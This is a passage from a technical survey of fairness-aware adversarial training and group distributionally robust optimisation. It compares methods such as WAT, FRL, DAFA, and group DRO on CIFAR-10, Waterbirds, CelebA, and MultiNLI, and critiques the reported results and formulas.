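CODAT clearly improves worst-class accuracy over PGD training. Average accuracy falls slightly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and by 4.3 points on STL10. On CIFAR-100, CODAT got 2% on the weakest class and PGD training got 1%, again a difference of one image. Zhi and colleagues combine the changes in worst-class and average accuracy into one score, the fairness elasticity coefficient.

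CODAT leads WAT by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on SVHN. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be chance, but a lead in all four rows is more convincing than a lead in any one. The WAT baseline also looks reliable, since its CIFAR-10 result nearly matches the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, Zhi and colleagues picked CODAT's radius after trying 20 values on CIFAR-10, which may have given CODAT an advantage there.

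The CFOL baseline is less credible. On STL10 under PGD attack, Zhi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 36.9% for PGD training and 26.5% for CFOL. Pethick and colleagues also got 36.9% for PGD training, but 37.6% for CFOL. Since the PGD training results match, the 11-point gap between the CFOL results suggests a difference in setup or an error. One known difference is that Zhi and colleagues kept CFOL's step size but halved the number of epochs, which gave its distribution less time to adapt. That might weaken CFOL's effect on the worst class, but it doesn't obviously explain such a large drop in the average.

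These tables don't include FAAL, although Zhi and colleagues discuss it as one of the two closest methods. FAAL's 33.7% on CIFAR-10 is slightly above CODAT's 32.3%, but the networks, training schedules and use of weight averaging differ too much to rank the two methods.

### Are CFOL's weights heuristic?

CFOL and WAT both choose class weights using algorithms with proven limits on regret, and Pethick and colleagues use that limit to derive a high-probability bound on the worst class's training loss. The two methods are therefore not heuristic in the usual sense, although Zhi and colleagues call them that and say their choice of weights lacks rigorous theory. CODAT's theorem covers only the choice of weights for given class losses, not whether the network converges.

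A weaker version of the criticism is fair. CFOL's distribution at a given step is usually not the worst one for the current network, because the guarantees for no-regret algorithms apply to totals over many steps. Pethick and colleagues also set the step size by experiment, far below the value their theory recommends. But CODAT's radius also comes from experiments, and its weights are exactly optimal only for the class losses measured in one batch (if none is negative). That batch is a small sample, while CFOL's approximate weights are based on a long history.

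### Noise in small batches

Zhang and colleagues found that FAAL's weights varied greatly from batch to batch, although their average over training matched the weak classes well. They regard the variation as a strength, because FAAL can adapt to rapid changes that methods updating once per epoch would miss. But the network hardly changes from one batch to the next, so most of the variation must come from which images are in each batch.

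The uncertainty set increases the effect of the noise, because the adversary always moves as far as the set allows, even when the differences between class losses are negligible. For a fixed set, multiplying every class loss by the same positive number or shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change the worst distribution. In a chi-squared ball with $\rho = 0.25$, losses of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 give weights of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.54, almost as uneven as those for losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. CFOL is less affected, because a small difference in loss adds only a small amount to its scores.

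If all ten classes had exactly the same risk, noise alone would determine the weights. With a typical spread of normally distributed noise, the class that looked worst would get a weight of about 0.19 in CODAT with $\rho = 0.3$, and about 0.4 or 0.5 in FAAL with $\tau = 0.5$, depending on the direction of the divergence. The effect averages out over many batches, because each class is equally likely to look worst, but it makes each update noisier. The noise also gives a class extra weight in batches where its images are unusually hard, so the method focuses partly on hard images as well as hard classes.

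This may be one reason why LCVaR helped so little in the experiments of Pethick and colleagues, where it also set weights from single batches. Its robust accuracy was 51.7% on average and 26.8% on the 20% tail. Both figures, and its robust accuracy on the weakest class, were only slightly higher than when training with attacks minimized the average loss. A cap gives each class either the full weight or none, except for at most one class in between, so a small change in the order of the classes can move a class from one extreme to the other. FAAL's smoother weights produced much larger gains, which suggests that single-batch estimates can work if the set of allowed weights is suitable.

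CIFAR-100 is harder because a typical batch has no images from about 28 classes and only one image from each of about 36 others. FAAL gives an absent class a margin of −1, the best possible value, so that the solver moves weight away from it. But with $\tau = 0.05$ the solver can't move all of it, because removing the weight from 28 classes would require a divergence of at least $\log(100/72) \approx 0.33$, the value when the remaining 72 have equal weights. The adversary therefore uses part of its divergence budget to separate absent classes from present ones, which doesn't help the weak classes.

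Leaving absent classes out of the calculation would avoid this. The same applies to CODAT, where recording a loss of zero for an absent class would inflate the variance. Larger batches, or batches with equal numbers from each class, would also help. Another option is to compute the weights from a running average of each class's loss over the last few dozen batches. This would reintroduce some delay, but far less than CFOL's accumulated scores do, and it would base each CIFAR-100 class's average on dozens of images instead of one or two.

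## Setting class weights and margins from held-out data

In worst-class adversarial training (WAT), Li and Liu (2023) measure each class's loss once per epoch on images held out from training, and use these losses to update the class weights with Hedge. A running average would make single-batch weights steadier, but it would still measure each class on images that the network is training on. Other methods use measurements like WAT's to change the attack itself, training weak classes on larger perturbations than strong ones.

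### One update per epoch

Li and Liu hold out 300 of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class. Each epoch of WAT then has three parts:

1. Train on the other 47,000 images, multiplying each class's TRADES loss by its current weight.
2. Attack the 3,000 held-out images and compute the average TRADES loss $L_y^{\text{val}}$ of each class $y$, as well as the average over all of them, $L_0^{\text{val}}$.
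3. Compute the next weights from the sum of all held-out losses so far:
$$q_y^{t+1} = \frac{\exp\left(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_y^{\text{val}}(\theta^i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} \exp\left(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_j^{\text{val}}(\theta^i)\right)}$$

Because the second part measures every class, WAT can use Hedge directly, without CFOL's sampling and division by probabilities. The main experiments use $\eta = 0.1$, so each epoch adds a tenth of each class's held-out loss to that class's score. CFOL adds about a tenth of the class's error rate per epoch, so the two distributions change at a broadly similar pace, though WAT's probably changes somewhat faster because a TRADES loss can exceed 1.

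After the last epoch, WAT returns the network from one of the epochs. As printed, the rule takes each class's lowest held-out loss over all epochs and returns the network that produced the largest of these minima. That network may be very bad at another class. Suppose one network has losses of 0.9 on cats and 0.5 on dogs, and a later one has 0.8 on cats and 1.5 on dogs. The minima are 0.8 for cats and 0.5 for dogs, so the rule returns the later network despite its loss of 1.5 on dogs. Li and Liu presumably meant to choose the network with the lowest worst-class loss, which is the first one.

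### The average as an extra class

WAT gives the average loss its own weight $q_0$, as if it were another class. This doesn't change the objective's maximum, because the average loss never exceeds the largest class loss. Li and Liu include it so that the learner can choose the ordinary training gradient directly.

The average does affect training, because it contains every class and so gives class $y$ a total weight of $q_y + q_0/k$. This resembles CFOL's mixing but is much weaker. With equally many held-out images per class, the score of the average is the mean of the class scores. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponentials, so $q_0$ can't exceed its starting value of $1/(k+1)$. With ten classes, the average adds at most 0.009 to each class's weight, compared with the 0.05 that CFOL guarantees.

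Suppose the score for cats is 2 higher than the scores of the other nine classes. Without the extra class, cats would have a weight of 0.45. With it, they have a total weight of 0.43, and $q_0$ has fallen from 0.09 to 0.07. The extra class therefore protects the other classes less as the weights become more uneven, which is when those classes need it most.

### What held-out images add and what they cost

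Held-out losses reveal memorisation, which can mislead CFOL. If a network memorises its training images of cats without improving on new ones, the held-out loss for cats stays high and WAT keeps the weight on that class. This helps only if the extra weight improves accuracy on new images of cats. If it just leads to more memorisation, WAT will keep adding weight without any benefit.

Holding out data removes 6% of the training set, which on CIFAR-100 is only 30 images per class. If the true robust accuracy of a class is 25%, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.5 points with 300 images and 8 points with 30.

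This noise does more harm in WAT than an equal amount of noise in FAAL's batches, because WAT uses the same held-out images every epoch. A class whose held-out images happen to be unusually hard gets too much weight throughout training. If the scores used error rates, a 2.5-point measurement error would add 0.25 to the class's score over 100 epochs and make its weight 1.3 times what it should be relative to the other classes' weights. An 8-point error would make it 2.2 times what it should be.

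The one-epoch delay matters less. An epoch is about 370 network updates, but the scores accumulate over many epochs, so updating them more often would change little in a long run. The delay is a drawback only in short runs, such as the two-epoch fine-tuning comparison with FAAL.

Li and Liu don't test the same algorithm with training losses, so it is unclear how much the held-out images contribute. A developer short of data could learn the weights with a held-out set and then train again on all the images with those weights fixed.

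### WAT's results

Li and Liu compare WAT with TRADES, two versions of fair robust learning (FRL) and the cost-sensitive learning of Benz and colleagues, which sets each class's weight according to its robust accuracy. The table shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean average | Clean weakest class | AutoAttack average | AutoAttack weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
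| FRL, weights only | 81.8% | 69.2% | 46.1% | 25.4% |
| FRL, weights and perturbations | 80.7% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 76.3% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

Compared with TRADES, WAT raised accuracy on the weakest class by 8.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.6. FRL's averages are practically the same as WAT's, although Li and Liu criticise FRL for sacrificing too much average accuracy. WAT's advantage over FRL is in the weakest class.

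Cost-sensitive learning's accuracy on its weakest class was only 0.9 points below WAT's, a gap that could easily be chance, but its average accuracy was 5.7 points lower. Its class accuracies were also much more equal. Under the CW attack, their standard deviation was about 5 points, compared with 12 for WAT and 16 for TRADES. Much of that equality came from lower accuracy on the stronger classes.

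Zhi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments were covered earlier, got almost the same result for the weakest class. With the larger Wide ResNet-34-10, Li and Liu themselves got 30.7%, compared with 20.9% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, WAT raised accuracy on the weakest class from 1% to 3%, a difference of two images.

### One weight set by hand

Li and Liu also trained networks with fixed class weights to show how hard the weights are to choose. They varied the weight of the weakest class, cat (class 4, counting from 1), and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes.

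Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1 points and lowered the average by only 0.09. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both. Perhaps another class, such as dog, had become the weakest by then.

Some of the first gain of 23.1 points only reversed the harm done by giving cats a weight of 0.05, when equal weights would give them 0.1. The experiment still suggests that a moderate fixed weight can help. Pethick and colleagues had found no benefit from fixed weights for the weakest class, but they gave it a weight of only about 0.115.

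### Fair robust learning

FRL, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead minimises the average robust error while limiting how far any class may fall behind the average. Like TRADES, it separates clean error from boundary error, the share of images that the network gets right until an attack changes the prediction. For each class $y$, neither type of error may exceed its average by more than a tolerance $\tau$, which is 5 or 7 percentage points in the experiments.

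FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each constraint a multiplier $\phi$, which begins at zero and acts as extra weight on that class's error. It repeatedly measures the errors on 300 held-out images per class and updates the multipliers. For clean error, the update is

$$\phi_y \leftarrow \phi_y + \alpha\left(R_y - \bar R - \tau\right),$$

where $R_y$ is the error of class $y$, $\bar R$ is the average error and $\alpha = 0.05$. If cats have a clean error of 34% and the average is 15%, a tolerance of 5 points leaves an excess of 14 points, and the multiplier rises by 0.007. Once cats are within the tolerance, it falls again. The theory requires multipliers of at least zero, but the printed algorithm has no step to enforce this. An implementation should reset negative values to zero, as with CODAT's negative weights.

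Xu and colleagues found that extra weight on the boundary error did not reduce it enough. They therefore added a second strategy, "remargin", which enlarges the training perturbations for classes with high boundary error. (Here a margin is the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, unlike the CW margin, which compares a network's scores.) Each class gets its own limit:

$$\epsilon_y \leftarrow \epsilon_y \exp\left(\alpha\left(R_y^{\text{bndy}} - \tau\right)\right)$$

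No limit may exceed 16/255, twice the size of the attack at test time, because very large perturbations damage clean accuracy. The printed formula probably lacks a term for the average boundary error. It enlarges the limit for any class whose boundary error is above 5%, and the average on CIFAR-10 is about 40%, so nearly every class's limit would grow until it reached 16/255.

The table gives errors rather than accuracies, with a PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD and a tolerance of 5 points:

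| Method | Worst clean error | Worst boundary error | Average robust error | Worst robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 39.1% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| FRL, weights only | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, perturbations only | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Adjusting the weights improved clean error more, adjusting the perturbations improved boundary error more, and adjusting both gave the lowest worst-class robust error. None of the three versions met its constraints on the test set. Even with both adjustments, the worst-class clean error was 9.8 points above the average, and the worst-class boundary error was 8.8 points above it.

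On SVHN, the combination reduced the worst robust error from 73.7% with PGD training to 64.0%, and the average from 46.4% to 43.9%. Helping the weakest class therefore doesn't always lower average accuracy.

### When a larger perturbation helps

Xu and colleagues tested weights and perturbations separately on the deer class. They first raised the weight on its boundary error to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes, which reduced boundary error but raised clean error. They then enlarged its training perturbations up to 2.5 times, which reduced boundary error and robust error without raising clean error.

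This is evidence only against adding weight to a boundary term like the one in TRADES. That term rewards stable predictions whether or not they are correct, so extra weight on it can make a network more stable but less accurate. CFOL and WAT instead multiply a class's whole loss, including the part that rewards correct answers.

In some cases, a larger perturbation limit still has an effect that no class weight can reproduce. Suppose images lie on a line, with the nearest training cat at 1, the nearest training dog at −1, and a perturbation limit of 0.5. Any boundary between −0.5 and 0.5 classifies all attacked training images correctly. The zero-one loss is then zero for both classes, so class weights have no effect. Raising the limit for cats to 0.9 rules out every boundary above 0.1, which leaves more room for new cats that fall closer to the dogs.

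If the attacked classes overlap, class weights and perturbation limits can have the same effect. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses two normally distributed classes with equal spread. Giving one class a larger perturbation limit moves the best boundary away from it by half the difference between the limits. That class then has fewer errors on clean data, and the other has more. The theorem's wording has this backwards, but its formulas and proof are correct. Giving the same class a larger weight also moves the boundary away from it, and the right weight moves it by the same amount.

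A developer can compare a weak class's robust accuracy on training images and held-out images. If only the held-out accuracy is low, there is little training error for a larger class weight to reduce, so a larger perturbation is worth trying. If both are low, it makes more sense to try a larger weight first, because the network already fails at the current perturbation limit.

Enlarging the perturbations for every class is not a substitute. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Xinsong Ma and colleagues that a larger perturbation limit in training makes robust accuracy vary more between classes. To counter this, Ma and colleagues added a penalty on the variance to the training loss.

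### Taking weight from similar classes

Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), by Lee and colleagues, takes weight mainly from the classes that the network confuses with a weak class, whereas most earlier methods take it from the easiest classes.

Two experiments motivate this. Lee and colleagues trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second, although the cat images were the same. In a ten-class network, a class's robust accuracy was correlated with its average distance from the other classes, but not with its spread. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation that the hard class is the one with the wider spread. The cat experiment is better evidence than the correlation with distance, because the distances come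 from the network's internal representations, and a network that confuses two classes will place them close together.

When a class gains accuracy from a near neighbour, the neighbour loses less than a distant class would for the same gain. In a simple example, three classes lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. Class A is at 0, B is at 2 and C is at −4, with boundaries halfway between neighbours. Moving the boundary between A and B far enough to give A 2 points of accuracy lowers B's accuracy by about 2.2 points. Moving the boundary between A and C to give A the same gain lowers C's accuracy by about 8.8 points, because so few examples of A lie near that boundary that it has to move much further. But the near neighbour of a weak class may also be weak. Here, B's error rises to 18.1%, the same as A's was at the start, so the worst-class error hardly improves.

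DAFA measures similarity with $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair in which $i$ is the harder class, DAFA adds $\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$ to the weight of $i$ and subtracts the same amount from the weight of $j$. Suppose that on attacked images of cats, the network gives an average probability of 0.25 to dog and 0.02 to car, and that it gives the correct class an average of 0.45 on attacked dogs and 0.80 on attacked cars. With $\lambda = 1$, DAFA moves 0.113 of weight from dogs to cats but only 0.016 from cars to cats, even though cars are easier than dogs.

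Each class's final weight multiplies both its cross-entropy on clean images and its perturbation limit, so a weight of 1.25 raises the limit from 8/255 to 10/255. DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs, from outputs already produced during training. It therefore needs no held-out images and almost no extra compute, but it can't detect memorisation.

Lee and colleagues also tested each use of the weights separately. Robust accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class was 21.3% with TRADES, 23.6% with class-specific perturbations, 28.1% with class-specific loss weights and 30.5% with both. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, but adding the perturbations raised accuracy by a further 2.4 percentage points.

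### CFA, BAT and a common comparison

Zeming Wei and colleagues observed that different classes have different best settings for adversarial training. Their class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adjusts each class's perturbation limit and regularisation during training, based on that class's robust accuracy. It also changes how the method averages the network's weights over time. Lee and colleagues describe CFA as regularising easy classes more strongly than hard ones, whereas FRL gives the largest perturbations to weak classes, so the two methods seem to apply the stronger attack to different classes.

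Balance adversarial training (BAT), by Chunyu Sun and colleagues, deals with two kinds of imbalance. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), attacks succeed more easily on some classes than others and push images towards some wrong classes more than others. BAT adjusts the strength and difficulty of the attack for each class to produce training images near the decision boundary.

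Lee and colleagues ran all of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the original code and tested them with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean average | Clean weakest class | Robust average | Robust weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
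| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 70.6% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA's clearest advantage over WAT is its average robust accuracy, which is 2.8 points higher, with standard deviations below 0.3 for both methods. Its 2-point lead on the weakest class is less certain because the standard deviations there are 1.0 and 1.3. CFA has the highest average, probably in part because it uses weight averaging, which DAFA did not use in this table.

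BAT has the best clean accuracy but is worse than TRADES on the weakest class under attack. On CIFAR-100, BAT likewise raised clean accuracy on the weakest class from 16.8% to 22.4%, while robust accuracy fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. A likely reason is that BAT trains the network on images near the decision boundary, which are milder than the full-strength attacks used in the test.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the methods trained for different numbers of epochs and FRL started from an existing robust network. Results for WAT on STL10 also conflict. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, WAT's robust accuracy on the weakest class was 6.7%, compared with 7.7% for TRADES and 10.7% for DAFA, but Zhi and colleagues found that WAT doubled the weakest-class robust accuracy of PGD training. Holding out images from STL10's small classes may partly explain the conflict.

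DAFA computes its weights once and then keeps them fixed, yet it did at least as well on CIFAR-10 as WAT, which updates its weights every epoch. Computing DAFA's weights after 10 epochs rather than 90 made little difference, giving 29.6% instead of 30.5% on the weakest class. This suggests that finding good weights matters more than continually revising them, although DAFA's larger perturbations also contributed to its result.

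### Changing labels and single images

Some later methods do not change the class weights. *Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* instead adjusts the soft labels, which are the probabilities that a trained teacher network assigns to each class and a student network learns to match. An earlier distillation method, Fair-ARD, gave more weight to the classes that are more vulnerable to attack.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries*, vary the perturbation for each image instead of each class. Their method can also reverse its direction. An anti-adversary is a perturbation that lowers the loss and so makes an image easier:

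$$x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

This could help with wrong labels. If a ship is labelled "cat", an ordinary attack makes the mistake more damaging, while an anti-adversary reduces its influence on training. The method uses either meta-learning or reinforcement learning to learn the direction and size of each perturbation from features such as the image's loss and margin. This is a much larger search than choosing ten class weights. A hard but correctly labelled cat can also look much like a mislabelled ship.

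Shah and colleagues (2026) list further work on differences between classes by Amerehi and Healy (2025), Mou and colleagues (2025) and Zhu and colleagues (2026).

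## Training for the worst group when groups are not classes

A network can be accurate on a class and still fail on one kind of image within it. Suppose it recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so accuracy on the class is high, but the network misclassifies a duck in a forest. Class weights do little to fix this, because most of the extra weight on waterbirds goes to birds on water. Worst-group training therefore weights smaller groups, each defined by a class and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land backgrounds.

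The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation. It holds for most of the training images, but the background doesn't make a bird a waterbird. Training on the average loss rewards a network for using such a shortcut as long as the exceptions are rare.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to study this problem. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The training set has 4,795 images:

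| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water.

Their other two data sets have natural correlations. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Gender is the attribute, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so the smallest of the six groups consists of pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

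The objective is the worst-class objective with $m$ groups in place of the classes. It has two levels, min-max, instead of three because no adversary perturbs the images. The network's only input is the image, so it can't use the group label at test time.

### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues call their method group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It starts with equal weights $q_g = 1/m$ and repeats five steps:

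1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly, then a training example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta, x, y)}$.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum.
5. Update the network with the weighted gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x, y)$.

For example, the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25, and the step size is $\eta_q = 0.1$. If the first example drawn is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, its group's weight rises to $0.25\,e^{0.2} \approx 0.305$. Dividing by the new sum of 1.055 reduces that weight to 0.289 and the other three to 0.237 each.

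This is the update in CFOL's reweighted variant, without the attack. In practice, each step uses a batch. An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version changes the group weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Why the weights lose their grip

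Each group's weight multiplies its gradient. If the loss on a group is close to zero, so is its gradient, and even a large weight has almost no effect. The group weights also stop changing, because their updates depend on the loss. A large network can get close to zero loss on every group by memorising the exceptions. It is then nearly optimal for both the average and worst-group objectives, even if it has learned nothing about ducks in forests beyond the 56 images it memorised.

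Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet50, an image network that they had pretrained weights for. With default settings, both average training and group DRO reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and CelebA. They then prevented the networks from fitting everything, in two separate experiments. One used a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, and raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other stopped training after a single epoch instead of 300 or 50. The table gives test accuracy on average and on the worst group:

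| Data set | Setting | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

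On CelebA, the clearest case, group DRO made no difference to the worst group's accuracy until regularisation kept the network from fitting every training image, and then it more than doubled that accuracy. In Sagawa and colleagues' own Waterbirds experiment, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 17 points with default settings, which contradicts their statement that it brings no improvement with those settings. Perhaps the weights had some effect before the network had fitted all the images.

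Regularisation alone lowers accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't memorise the exceptions, minimising the average loss makes it fit the majority at their expense. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, average training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

On MultiNLI, early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%. Stronger $\ell_2$ penalties didn't help there, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the network. Adversarial training may need less regularisation, because attacks make the training images much harder to fit. This would help explain why CFOL and FAAL improve the weakest class without such strong regularisation.

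### Small groups and imperfect groups

Regularisation doesn't close the gap between training and test accuracy equally for every group. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss before comparing the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left( \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

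Here $\hat L_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equal when the training loss on the smaller one is about 0.23 lower.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points. With $C = 4$, accuracy rose on the small Waterbirds groups but fell on the large ones.

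Group DRO also tolerates some error in the choice of groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. This gave 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% when training minimized the average loss.

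### When DRO returns the average-training classifier

DRO can also coincide with average training for a reason unrelated to overfitting. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied an adversary that reweights individual examples, with a limit on how far the reweighted distribution can diverge from the training distribution. They proved that under the zero-one loss, ranking models by their worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error, except that models whose worst-case error has reached 100% are tied.

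The reason is simple. Every misclassified example has a loss of 1 and every other example has a loss of 0, so the adversary moves weight from correct examples to errors, and it makes no difference which errors receive it. The result depends only on the error rate $R$. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case error is

$$R + \sqrt{\rho R(1-R)}$$

until it reaches 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, an average error of 10% gives a worst case of 31%, and an average error of 11% gives 33%. Fewer errors on average always means fewer errors in the worst case.

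Hu and colleagues also proved two results for the losses networks train on, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a single output score, as in many two-class problems, any point where DRO training converges is also a stationary point of training on the average of a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, so this kind of DRO may both fail to protect against shifts and be more sensitive to bad data.

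These theorems don't apply if the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. Suppose one model has errors of 5% and 15% on two groups of equal size, and another has 11% on both. If the adversary can reweight single examples, the first model does better because its average error is lower, at 10% compared with 11%. If the adversary has the same radius but can only reweight whole groups, the worst-case errors are 13.5% and 11%, so the second model does better.

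Hu and colleagues drew the same conclusion and recommended that developers choose the groups from what they know about likely shifts. Their result is therefore a poor reason to restrict the weights on classes, although Zhang and colleagues cite it to support FAAL's small uncertainty set. The noise in small batches is a better reason for the restriction.

Hu and colleagues tested linear models with classes as the groups and a KL ball of radius 0.5. On the Adult data set, training on the average loss gave a worst-case error of 30.4% under shifts between classes. Weighting single examples left this error at 30.4%, while weighting classes reduced it to 19.1% but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the Satimage data set, weighting classes raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% without improving the worst case.

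### Does balancing the data do as well?

Developers can avoid the adversary by balancing the groups before they minimise the average loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways to do this. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Equal sampling keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often.

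They gave every method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, including results for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
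| Equal sampling of classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Over all four data sets, group DRO averaged 80.5% and subsampling 78.8%. The whole lead came from MultiNLI; on the other three data sets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Subsampling was also about seven times faster. On Waterbirds it trained on just 224 images, 56 from each group, although the network had learned general visual features from ImageNet.

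Much of group DRO's original 28-point gain over average training on Waterbirds probably reflects a poorly tuned baseline. In the final comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, which tuned each method, average training reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, including the batch size, and got 85.5% and 87.1%. The gain on CelebA holds up better, at about 7 points.

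*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can lower a support vector machine's worst-group error when the data has heavy tails. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the classes, so extreme points determine its boundary. With heavy tails, larger groups contain more extreme points, which can push the boundary towards a smaller group. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

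The case for balancing is weaker on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar gap there, with 64.8% for equal sampling and 77.7% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is an exception because its shortcut is of limited use, since only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words. Equal sampling also draws each example from the smallest group about 44 times as often as each example from the largest. This may not be the right amount of extra weight, because group size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

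Balancing would change nothing for the CIFAR-10 classes in the earlier sections, because they are already equal in size. A learned distribution can still weight them differently, since it responds to loss rather than size. Balancing is therefore a good first choice for data like Waterbirds, where the weak groups do badly largely because they are rare, but it can't replace a learned distribution when classes are equally common.

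Exact balance may not be necessary either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a linear classifier would perform after training on each of 117,649 mixes of four groups with normally distributed features. Equal shares gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the mixes, including some that were far from balanced, gave at least 91.8%. A developer collecting new data could therefore settle for a cheaper mix. However, these accuracies are averages over the groups, so they don't directly show how the worst group would do.

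### Groups that can't improve

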